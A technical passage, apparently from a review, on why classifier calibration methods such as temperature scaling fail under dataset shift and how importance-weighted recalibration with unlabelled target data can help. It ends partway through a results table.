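Hekler and colleagues conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from the training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture. Their experiment shows that the architecture alone is not enough to produce this behaviour. But fine-tuning changed the images, the number of classes and the training procedure together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. If fine-tuning removed the initial underconfidence, the signed gap would explain the return of the usual pattern even if the models had lost no robustness.

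Pretraining still helps calibration after fine-tuning. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned several large pretrained networks on their eight tasks. These included DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions. Under natural shifts, the resulting classifiers were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibrator the researchers used. After also comparing models of different sizes, they attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than size.

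This does not contradict the BiT results, because Minderer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining on clean images, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on shifted images. A developer with a small medical dataset should probably start from a pretrained network, but should measure its signed gap again after fine-tuning.

### Evidence from more recent models

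ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA date from 2022 and 2023, so their underconfidence may not be typical of current models. *Beyond Accuracy* provides a more recent comparison with satellite models, whose calibration worsened sharply under corruption.

Some of these models may also have been slightly underconfident on clean images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE of one model, Panopticon, by 0.018, 0.027 and 0.039 at cloud severities 1, 3 and 5. It lowered the ECE of another, DOFA-Base, by 0.017 at severity 1 but raised it by 0.043 and 0.058 at severities 3 and 5. Both patterns could arise if the scaling raised the models' confidence to correct for this underconfidence.

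Any such underconfidence was far too small to offset the effect of the shift, so a newer model can start out underconfident and still become badly overconfident.

### CLIP without task-specific training

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. It works in four steps:

1. A text network turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", into a list of numbers called an embedding.
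2. An image network turns the photograph into an embedding of the same length.
3. The logit for each class is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction), multiplied by a fixed scale τ.
4. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, tested a common version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and four of its variants.

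| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.020 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 0.031 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 0.035 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 0.049 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 0.083 |

CLIP's accuracy fell by about 21 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. Its average confidence must have fallen by at least 13 points, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than ECE. The plain network in Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test lost about as much accuracy but only 6 points of confidence.

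As with the Instagram-trained network on ImageNet-R, part of this stability may come from the training data, because CLIP's captioned web images probably included drawings. ImageNet is also not the distribution CLIP was trained on.

CLIP has low ECE but is not the best classifier. ConvNeXt is almost 20 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, and temperature scaling lowers its ECE there to a level similar to CLIP's.

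CLIP's calibration varies by task. Jiang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.022 on photographs of food, 0.072 on satellite images and 0.082 on textures. On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, CLIP was underconfident, with an accuracy of 93.3% and an ECE of 0.051.

Adapting CLIP to unlabelled test images can make its calibration worse. Five adaptation methods raised its average ECE on the four ImageNet variants from 0.050 to between 0.109 and 0.285, mostly by raising confidence more than accuracy. On Caltech101, where CLIP's confidence was too low, one of these methods reduced ECE to 0.017.

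### Prompt tuning and unseen classes

Developers can improve CLIP on a particular task by prompt tuning. The simplest method, CoOp, replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers learned from a few labelled images per class, while both of CLIP's networks stay fixed. Researchers usually tune the prompt on half of a dataset's classes, then test it on those classes and the unseen ones. Unseen classes are a dataset shift in the broad sense, although they fit none of the standard types.

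*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt tuning made CLIP underconfident on tuned classes and overconfident on unseen ones. On unseen classes, averaged over 11 datasets, CoOp had an ECE of 0.125 and an accuracy of 68.3%, compared with 0.044 and 74.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Moving from tuned to unseen classes therefore raises confidence relative to accuracy, as image corruption usually does.

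CoOp is an unfavourable example. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) tested nine prompt-tuning methods on CLIP and on SigLIP, a similar model, in *M-PFT*. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

| Model | Classes | Zero-shot accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Zero-shot ECE | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Tuned | 69.2% | 82.0% | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| CLIP | Unseen | 74.9% | 74.1% | 0.047 | 0.060 |
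| SigLIP | Tuned | 77.7% | 86.5% | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| SigLIP | Unseen | 81.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 | 0.043 |

Tuning slightly lowered average accuracy and worsened average calibration on unseen classes for both CLIP and SigLIP. On the tuned classes, it greatly raised accuracy and improved SigLIP's calibration. CLIP's ECE on unseen classes ranged from 0.037 to 0.126, depending on the tuning method.

Ahamed and colleagues explain the two kinds of error through the class embeddings. If tuning moves the embeddings of two classes closer together, CLIP has less room to prefer one over the other. For two classes j and k separated by an angle θ, their probabilities must satisfy

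|log(pⱼ/pₖ)| ≤ 2τ sin(θ/2)

With τ = 100, the approximate value in CLIP, an angle of 1° between two class embeddings limits the confidence between those classes to 0.85. At 5°, the limit is about 0.9998. The bound therefore matters only for nearly identical embeddings and cannot by itself explain underconfidence in general. The researchers found only a weak correlation between their angle measure and ECE across datasets for the tuned classes.

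The experiments with MaPLe, a method that tunes both the text and image sides of CLIP, are stronger evidence. In these experiments, one added training penalty keeps the class embeddings apart, and another keeps each embedding close to its original position in CLIP.

| Training | ECE, tuned classes | ECE, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MaPLe | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Keep classes apart | 0.025 | 0.068 |
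| Stay close to original CLIP | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| Both | 0.028 | 0.041 |

Keeping the classes apart helped only on the tuned classes. Staying close to the original CLIP gave most of the improvement on unseen classes, which suggests that overconfidence there comes largely from the embeddings moving during tuning. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025), which also uses the original model as a reference, found that fine-tuning mostly caused overconfidence and occasionally underconfidence. Its method corrects each prediction according to how far the input has moved from its position in the original CLIP.

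Tuning does not always appear to harm calibration when the images change. Across five ImageNet variants, Ahamed and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.039 for zero-shot CLIP and 0.030 for MaPLe on the classes it was tuned on, with accuracy rising from 60.5% to 70.2%. However, they report the same zero-shot accuracy for tuned and unseen classes, which suggests that they measured it on all the classes together. If MaPLe had only half as many classes to choose from, its task was easier, and the comparison cannot show that tuning improved calibration. A developer who tunes CLIP should compare it with the zero-shot model on the same images and class list.

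## Why recalibration fitted on in-distribution data fails under shift

A calibrator fitted on source data corrects the errors a model makes on that data. Under dataset shift, accuracy at a given confidence usually falls, and the calibration set does not show by how much. The correction is then too small, and for some models it goes in the wrong direction. Even a calibrator fitted on unlimited source data would have this problem.

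### Inputs with the same confidence can differ in difficulty

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, divide calibration into two tasks: sorting inputs into groups, and estimating how often each outcome occurs within each group. A calibrator fitted after training does only the estimating. The model has already done the sorting, because all inputs with the same confidence form one group. With unlimited source data, the best such calibrator would replace a confidence of c with

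A_p(c) = E_p[accuracy(x) | confidence = c]

Here accuracy(x) is the probability that the predicted class is correct for input x, and the average is taken over source inputs. After a shift, the correct value is A_q(c), the same average taken over target inputs. The two averages can differ even under pure covariate shift, as in the earlier example of easy and hard images.

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to some clear photographs and some blurred ones. It is right on 98% of the clear ones and 58% of the blurred ones. At that confidence, 80% of the source photographs are clear, compared with 20% of the target photographs:

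- Source accuracy: 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90
- Target accuracy: 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.66

A confidence of 0.9 matches the classifier's accuracy on the source data, so a perfect calibrator fitted to that data leaves it unchanged, even though it is 24 percentage points too high on the target data.

The size of the error follows from the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is above 1 for inputs that become more common:

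A_q(c) − A_p(c) = Cov_p[w(x), accuracy(x) | c] / E_p[w(x) | c]

In the example, clear photographs have a weight of 0.25 and blurred ones a weight of 4. The average weight is 1 and the covariance is −0.24. Calibration is preserved under the shift when the covariance is zero, which happens if all inputs with that confidence are equally difficult, or if the shift makes neither easy nor hard inputs relatively more common.

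In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimated how much difficulty varies among images with similar confidence, for 15 networks trained on ImageNet. They split these images into groups using the network's internal features and compared the groups' accuracies. They found little or no difference on ordinary ImageNet images, but substantial differences for most networks on ImageNet-R, and the same effect on ImageNet-C.

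Recalibrating a small ConvNeXt with isotonic regression did not remove the differences in calibration between groups of ImageNet-R images. The recalibrated model was calibrated on average, but it was strongly overconfident on one group and underconfident on another. The groups seemed to differ in how realistic the images were and in the type of rendition.

The result on ordinary ImageNet images is less reassuring than it looks, because a group of images can be too rare to notice in the source data and still dominate the target data. If a share s of the images at some confidence are hard, and accuracy on them is lower by d than on the rest, the variance of accuracy at that confidence is s(1 − s)d². With d = 0.4, the variance is 0.0016 when 1% of the images are hard and 0.04 when half are. The method also gives only a lower bound on the variation. Some target images, such as tattoos of ImageNet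 objects, may have almost no counterpart in the source data, so accuracy on them has almost no influence on the calibrator.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

In the example above, confidence stayed at 0.9. In practice, confidence usually falls under shift, and a temperature fitted on source data would still work if confidence fell as much as accuracy.

In a two-class classifier, the margin m is the difference between the two logits, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose, for simplicity, that every source input has a margin of 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95, and that accuracy is 0.90. A confidence of 0.90 requires a margin of log(0.90/0.10) = 2.197, so the fitted temperature is 3/2.197 = 1.37. On the target data, the margin drops to 2.4 and accuracy to 0.66.

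| Data | Margin | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 1.37 | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| Target | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3.6 |

Temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error on the source data, but on the target data it only lowers the signed gap from 0.26 to 0.19, leaving about three quarters of the error.

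For the source temperature to be right on the target data as well, the margin would have to shrink in proportion to the log-odds of a right answer:

m_q / m_p = log(a_q/(1 − a_q)) / log(a_p/(1 − a_p))

where a_p and a_q are the two accuracies. Here the right-hand side is 0.663/2.197, or about 0.30. The margin would have had to fall by 70%, to about 0.9, but it fell by only 20%. A fixed temperature divides every margin by the same number, so it cannot make up the difference.

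In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared mean confidence with accuracy under many shifts, before and after fitting a temperature on source data. The table gives the average absolute gap between the two, in percentage points, for some of their 20 groups of test sets.

| Shift | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
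| Amazon product reviews by new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| FMoW satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Living17, familiar subtypes | 18.3 | 10.5 |
| Living17, new subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 |
| Entity30, familiar subtypes | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Entity30, new subtypes | 44.0 | 26.3 |

The average gap shrank in all 20 groups, by between 27% and 70%, though it may have grown on individual test sets. The models were mostly standard networks trained from scratch, which tend to start overconfident. A temperature above 1 reduces this overconfidence, but usually not by enough.

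### Unseen subtypes

The largest remaining gaps come from new subtypes of known classes. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied this shift in detail. They trained image classifiers to predict broad classes such as "dog" or "bear", then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. The images were of ordinary quality and the broad label was still correct. Their main datasets were Living17, a similar set of man-made objects called Nonliving26, and two larger ones:

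- ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, with 383 subtypes used in training and 3,872 held out.
- iNaturalist-25 has 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species used in training and as many held out.

Su and colleagues also corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the unseen ones. They could then compare how much confidence fell under each kind of shift for the same loss of accuracy. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, in percentage points.

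| Dataset | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost on unseen subtypes | Confidence lost under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Living17 | 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving26 | 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Confidence fell too little under both corruption and unseen subtypes, but on three of the four datasets it fell about half as much on unseen subtypes as under corruption. How well a source-fitted temperature transfers therefore depends on the type of shift as well as the accuracy lost. A developer who tests a temperature only on corrupted images may overestimate how well it will work on new subtypes.

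One explanation is that a network trained only on broad labels represents all subtypes of a class in much the same way. Su and colleagues measured how far each image lay from the familiar classes in the network's internal features, and found that unseen subtypes lay slightly closer than familiar ones. A network pretrained on ImageNet's detailed labels separated the two better. From familiar to unseen subtypes on ImageNet-25, its confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, and its ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2.

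Calibration also worsened much more for some classes than for others. ImageNet-25 has 117 training subtypes of dog, and ECE for dogs rose only from 1.4 to 2.2 points. It has three subtypes of big cat, and ECE for big cats rose from 2 to 81 points as accuracy fell from 96% to 5%. In a controlled experiment with a fixed number of training images, ECE rose by 31 points when each class had one subtype and by 23 points when each had four. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter apart from the number of images, and a calibrator fitted after training cannot add that variety.

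### When recalibration makes calibration worse

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift when the model is underconfident on the source data. Suppose a two-class model has a logit margin of 1.7 on the source data, which gives a confidence of 0.85, but its accuracy is 0.90. The fitted temperature is 1.7/2.197 = 0.77, which raises confidence to 0.90. On the target data, the margin falls to 1.4 and accuracy falls to 0.78. Confidence there would be 0.80 without scaling, but scaling raises it to 0.86, which increases the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.02 to 0.08.

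| Data | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 0.77 | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Target | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.11 |

Without recalibration, the model would have been almost calibrated on the target data, with a signed gap of 0.02. Recalibration increased the gap to 0.08 because it raised confidence when it should have lowered it slightly.

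In general, a calibrator that changes mean confidence by d shrinks the signed gap only if the gap had the opposite sign to d and was more than half d's size. Here d is +0.06 and the gap was already positive, so recalibration widens it. Raising confidence still helps if the shift is mild enough to leave the model underconfident by more than half the increase.

This explains why temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error on heavily corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues report that all four calibrators they tested raised the error, which suggests that the cause was the source data rather than the form of the calibrator. The source data may also explain the results on the Criteo advertising data and for Swin-Tiny under cloud in *Beyond Accuracy*. Under cloud, scaling raised Swin-Tiny's ECE by about as much as the model's total ECE on clean images, which would be consistent with the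 model being underconfident on clean images.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the ECE of one network, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, fell as corruption grew more severe. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with severity, as did that of every other model they tested. They suspect that label smoothing caused the original decrease.

A fitted temperature below 1 is a warning sign because the calibrator will raise confidence on new data, where accuracy may well be lower. The developer can still use the calibrator if the expected shift is mild, but should first compare the model with and without it on shifted test data.

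### One temperature for clean and shifted inputs

Many systems receive a mixture of ordinary and shifted inputs. Suppose half the inputs come from the source data in the overconfident example, which needed T = 1.37, and half from the target data, which needed T = 3.6. Even with labels from this mixture, no single temperature suits both halves. Minimising the negative log-likelihood on the mixture gives T = 2.02.

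| Inputs | Accuracy | Confidence with T = 2.02 | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean half | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| Shifted half | 0.66 | 0.77 | +0.11 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |

The overall gap is almost zero, but the model is underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on shifted ones. The best temperature also depends on the share of inputs that are shifted. If only 10% were shifted, it would be about 1.47, which would leave the shifted inputs overconfident by 0.18.

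Su and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. Temperatures fitted on familiar subtypes were between 1.2 and 1.7. For comparison, they also fitted temperatures on labeled data from the unseen subtypes, and these were about 2 to 3. The higher temperatures reduced ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points, so rescaling the logits was enough to correct most of the average overconfidence there. But they also raised ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10 points.

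Using each temperature only where it fits would require distinguishing familiar inputs from unseen subtypes, which standard novelty scores did poorly. For the ResNet-50, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar inputs flagged only 12% to 16% of unseen subtypes on three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist-25.

Shift can also make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet-25, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for familiar subtypes, but 78% of the time for unseen ones. Even the right temperature would not fix this, because a single temperature hardly changes the order of the confidences.

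Choosing a calibrator also involves a tradeoff between clean and shifted inputs. On five of the eight datasets in Roschewitz and colleagues' study, methods with better calibration on natural shifts tended to have worse calibration on source data. In the study's ensembles of three networks, fitting a temperature for each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one temperature to the average, but higher ECE on source data for five datasets.

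Fitting a temperature to an ensemble on source data can worsen its calibration under shift, probably because the average of several calibrated networks is somewhat underconfident on source data. The fitted temperature removes that underconfidence, which would have offset part of the overconfidence caused by shift. The choice between better calibration on source data and on shifted data should depend on the share of inputs the developer expects to be shifted.

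### Do flexible calibrators transfer worse?

A flexible calibrator can fit A_p(c) more closely than a single temperature can. Because the shift changes this curve, the closer fit might worsen calibration on target data. Su and colleagues tested this by fitting temperature scaling and the more flexible vector scaling on familiar subtypes and comparing the two. The table gives ECE in percentage points for the ResNet-50.

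| Dataset | Subtypes | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | Familiar | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| | Unseen | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living17 | Familiar | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| | Unseen | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving26 | Familiar | 4.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| | Unseen | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNaturalist-25 | Familiar | 10.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| | Unseen | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

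Temperature scaling reduced ECE on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, but it remained far higher than on familiar ones. Vector scaling did worse on unseen subtypes on every dataset except ImageNet-25. The pattern was similar for the other architectures. In 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, vector scaling left a larger difference in ECE between unseen and familiar subtypes than temperature scaling did, and all three exceptions were on ImageNet-25.

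Su and colleagues suggest that vector scaling may overfit the familiar subtypes. The table supports a simpler version of that explanation, because on the three datasets where vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on unseen subtypes, it also did worse on new images of familiar ones. Vector scaling can reproduce any temperature by giving every class the same multiplier, so with enough data and a good fit it should rarely do worse. It probably overfitted the individual calibration images, or the fitting procedure stopped before reaching the best solution. On ImageNet-25, the largest dataset, it did slightly better on both kinds of subtype. These results are therefore better evidence about fitting many parameters than about how flexible calibrators respond to shift.

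Other comparisons also show no consistent disadvantage. In Hekler and colleagues' corruption tests, the advantage of isotonic regression and spline calibration narrowed but rarely reversed. On their four medical datasets without added shift, temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable calibrators. One of those datasets has only 780 images, which favours methods with few parameters. Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences between calibrators on natural shifts after accounting for whether the calibration set included unrelated outlier images.

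Flexible calibrators lose their advantage under shift because they follow the source calibration curve more closely, which helps little when the target curve is far from it. On ImageNet-25, vector scaling beat temperature scaling by 0.4 points on the familiar subtypes, but ECE on unseen subtypes was more than 16 points with either method. Temperature scaling is the safer choice when the calibration set is small. With a large set, the choice of calibrator matters much less than having some information about the target data.

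### Why some assumption is needed

Unlabelled target inputs provide some of this information, but not enough by themselves. The argument is short:

1. Take two target distributions with exactly the same inputs but different labels. Among inputs with confidence 0.9, the classifier is right 90% of the time in one and 66% of the time in the other.
2. The source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in both cases. Any method that uses only these produces the same calibrator for both.
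3. That calibrator replaces 0.9 with some number r. The errors |r − 0.90| and |r − 0.66| add up to at least 0.24, so r is wrong by at least 0.12 for one of the two targets.

Such pairs can arise from ordinary changes. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without it. In the source hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia, so 60% of X-rays show the shadow and 75% of the patients with a shadow have pneumonia. In a second hospital, 78% of X-rays show it. There are at least two possible explanations:

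- **Covariate shift.** The second hospital receives more patients with shadows, but a shadow means the same as before. The right probability of pneumonia is still 75%.
- **Label shift.** Pneumonia is more common there, affecting 80% of patients. A shadow now means pneumonia in 0.72/0.78, or 92%, of cases.

The X-rays are the same under both explanations. A calibrator that is right for one is off by 17 points for the other.

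Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even someone with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible q(y|x). Their example also pairs a covariate shift with a label shift. The theorem is about accuracy, but it extends to calibration. A calibrated classifier's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so a method that guaranteed calibration on every target would reveal accuracy without labels, which the theorem rules out.

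A method can still work well on shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues' technique for predicting accuracy from unlabelled data was off by less than 5 points for most groups of test sets. But its error was 7 to 18 points on the groups with new subtypes, where its implicit assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy held less well.

The labels can change even when the images stay the same. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used CIFAR-10 test images that had each been labelled by about 51 people. The temperature fitted to the full distribution of human answers was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one fitted to ordinary single labels. A model needs lower confidence to reflect people's disagreement about some images. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different images and with different loss functions, which may explain part of the difference.

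An assumption of covariate shift or label shift can determine q(y|x), but it does not make recalibration easy. Under covariate shift, a developer also has to know or estimate the ratio of each input's frequency after the shift to its frequency before. Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if this ratio is unknown and can vary arbitrarily.

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption, but they cannot confirm one. If fewer than 30% or more than 90% of the second hospital's X-rays showed the shadow, a change in the frequency of pneumonia alone could not explain it. If 78% showed the shadow, such a change could explain it, but so could other differences. The hospital would need to know whether its referral policy differs, or test some patients for pneumonia.

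## Recalibrating with unlabelled data from the new distribution

With labelled source data and unlabelled target data, a developer can sometimes estimate how accurate a classifier will be on the target data. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target data, then fits an ordinary calibrator. It works well when the weights are known, but developers usually have to estimate them, with mixed results. Some newer methods need no weights. Developers can also use the unlabelled data to adapt the classifier itself, which often raises accuracy but can make the classifier more overconfident.

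### Why weighting works

A calibrator minimises a loss ℓ(x, y) averaged over labelled examples, such as the negative log-likelihood for temperature scaling. The developer wants the average over target examples but has no labels for them. Under covariate shift, the source examples are enough:

E_q[ℓ(x, y)] = ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) q(x) p(y|x) dy dx
= ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) p(y|x) dy dx
= E_p[w(x) ℓ(x, y)]

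The first line replaces q(y|x) with p(y|x), since the two are equal under covariate shift. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires every kind of target input to occur in the source data too. Pampari and Ermon (2020) point out in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that the result applies to any calibrator fitted by minimising such a loss.

In the earlier example, 1,000 source photographs have a confidence of 0.9. Weighting the clear ones by 0.25 and the blurred ones by 4 makes them match the target data, in which 80% of photographs with that confidence are blurred.

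| | Photographs | Right | Weight | Weighted photographs | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 784 | 0.25 | 200 | 196 |
| Blurred | 200 | 116 | 4 | 800 | 464 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | – | 1,000 | 660 |

The weighted accuracy is 0.66, which is the true accuracy on the target data. If the classifier has two classes, weighted temperature scaling gives T = 3.3 and lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.66. Without weights, T would be 1.

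The price is a less precise estimate, because 200 photographs now supply 80% of the total weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The 1,000 weighted photographs give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 308 labelled target photographs would. The standard error is about 0.03, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 labelled target photographs.

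### Estimating the weights

Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately is very hard for images. Developers instead train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. This needs no class labels. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both and gives input x a probability g(x) of coming from the source, then

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

In the example, a perfect discriminator would give clear photographs a probability of 0.8 and blurred ones 0.2, which leads to the correct weights of 0.25 and 4.

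Small errors in g matter most for inputs that are rare in the source data. A probability of 0.01 gives a weight of 99, while 0.02 gives 49. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) and *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) both derive bounds on the error in the weights. The bounds multiply the discriminator's mean squared error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest weight. That factor is 625 when U is 4 and 100 million when U is 99. These are worst cases, but they explain why all weighting methods are designed to avoid large weights.

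The discriminator also has to be well calibrated, since the weights come directly from its probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore fit a temperature to the discriminator before using it.

A discriminator trained on raw images can often separate the two datasets almost perfectly, which produces weights that are either near zero or extremely large. Researchers therefore usually train it on a network's internal features. Many also use domain adaptation, which trains the network on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, often so that a discriminator cannot separate their features. This makes the weights smaller and more stable.

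Aligning the features can also remove the information that the weights depend on, so covariate shift in the images does not guarantee covariate shift in the features. If the features no longer distinguish clear photographs from blurred ones, every weight is 1, and the calibrator leaves the confidence at 0.9 when it should be 0.66.

### Three weighted methods

Three methods from 2020 use the same kind of weights but minimise different losses.

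| Method | What it minimises | How it limits the effect of large weights |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Weighted squared error | Aligned features and an extra weight of ½ for every example |
| Pampari and Ermon | The calibrator's usual loss, weighted | Network features, aligned if the model is domain-adapted, and normalised weights |
| TransCal, by Wang and colleagues | Weighted expected calibration error (ECE) | Aligned features, a learned exponent and a variance correction |

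Park and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the squared error on target data. In this bound, each source example has weight w + ½. The extra ½ makes the result less dependent on a few examples with large weights, but it also biases the result towards the source data. In the example of clear and blurred photographs, the extra ½ would raise the confidence from 0.66 to 0.74.

They tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST and USPS and on photographed house numbers from SVHN. They also used Office-31, which contains pictures of 31 kinds of office object, taken from Amazon or shot with a webcam or a DSLR camera. The table gives ECE on the target data in percentage points.

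| Source → target | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

The full method beat temperature scaling in every row, but its results were unstable. On the shift from MNIST to SVHN, its ECE had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over ten runs on the same data. Nearly all the MNIST digits had weights close to zero, so the result depended on a few digits whose weights changed from run to run.

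In the shift from DSLR to Amazon, temperature scaling nearly doubled ECE. The classifier was right on 30% of the Amazon pictures, but its average confidence after scaling was about 96%. The calibration set had only 74 pictures. If the network classified almost all of them correctly, the fitted temperature would have pushed every confidence towards 1. Weighting the calibration pictures could not prevent this, because correct predictions can't be used to estimate how often the classifier will be wrong, however they are weighted.

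Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting with known weights. They built two-class datasets from CIFAR-10 and changed the class ratio between the source and target data. For example, a change from 1:4 to 4:1 gives weights of 4 and 0.25. For this shift, ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.124, while weighted temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.030, almost as low as the 0.027 they achieved with target labels. This test is favourable because the weights depend on the class of each image and the change is really a label shift. When they added enough noise to the correct weights, weighted calibration became worse than no calibration.

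When the weights were estimated, the benefit of weighting depended on the calibrator. Across 20 pairs of source and target datasets, weighting improved temperature scaling on 11 and worsened it on 9. Twelve of the pairs came from Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of object in four styles: artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The table gives the average ECE over those 12 pairs. It uses the multi-class form of Platt scaling, which has many more parameters than temperature scaling.

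| Calibrator | Source data, unweighted | Source data, weighted | Labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

Without any calibrator, average ECE was 0.103. Unweighted Platt scaling increased it, but adding weights brought it below 0.103. This may be because a calibrator with many parameters fits the source data more closely, so weights that make those data resemble the target improve it more.

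### TransCal's corrections

In TransCal, Wang and colleagues minimise a weighted version of ECE rather than the squared error, because the squared error also reflects accuracy. The identity above applies to losses averaged over individual examples, but ECE compares averages within bins, so the weights have to enter each bin's accuracy, mean confidence and size.

TransCal replaces each weight w with w^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. A smaller λ brings the weights closer together. In the example of clear and blurred photographs, the exponent trades precision against bias:

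| λ | Weights | Share of blurred photographs | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and 4 | 80% | 0.66 | 308 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 50% | 0.78 | 640 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 20% | 0.90 | 1,000 |

If the weights are correct, any λ below 1 pulls the estimate away from the true value of 0.66, but shrinking badly estimated weights may help. TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together to minimise the estimated calibration error. This is a weakness because the λ that gives the lowest estimate may not give the most accurate one.

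The variance correction uses quantities whose true averages are known. For example, correct weights average 1 over the source distribution. Suppose the average weight in one sample is 1.1, and samples with a high average weight tend to give high estimates of calibration error. The estimate is then probably too high, so TransCal lowers it. A second correction does the same with the classifier's accuracy on the source data.

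The next table compares the methods by ECE, in percentage points. The image classifiers used MDD, a domain adaptation method. In VisDA, classifiers are trained on computer-generated images of 12 kinds of object and tested on real images. The reviews come from four Amazon product categories.

| Data | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Temperature fitted with target labels |
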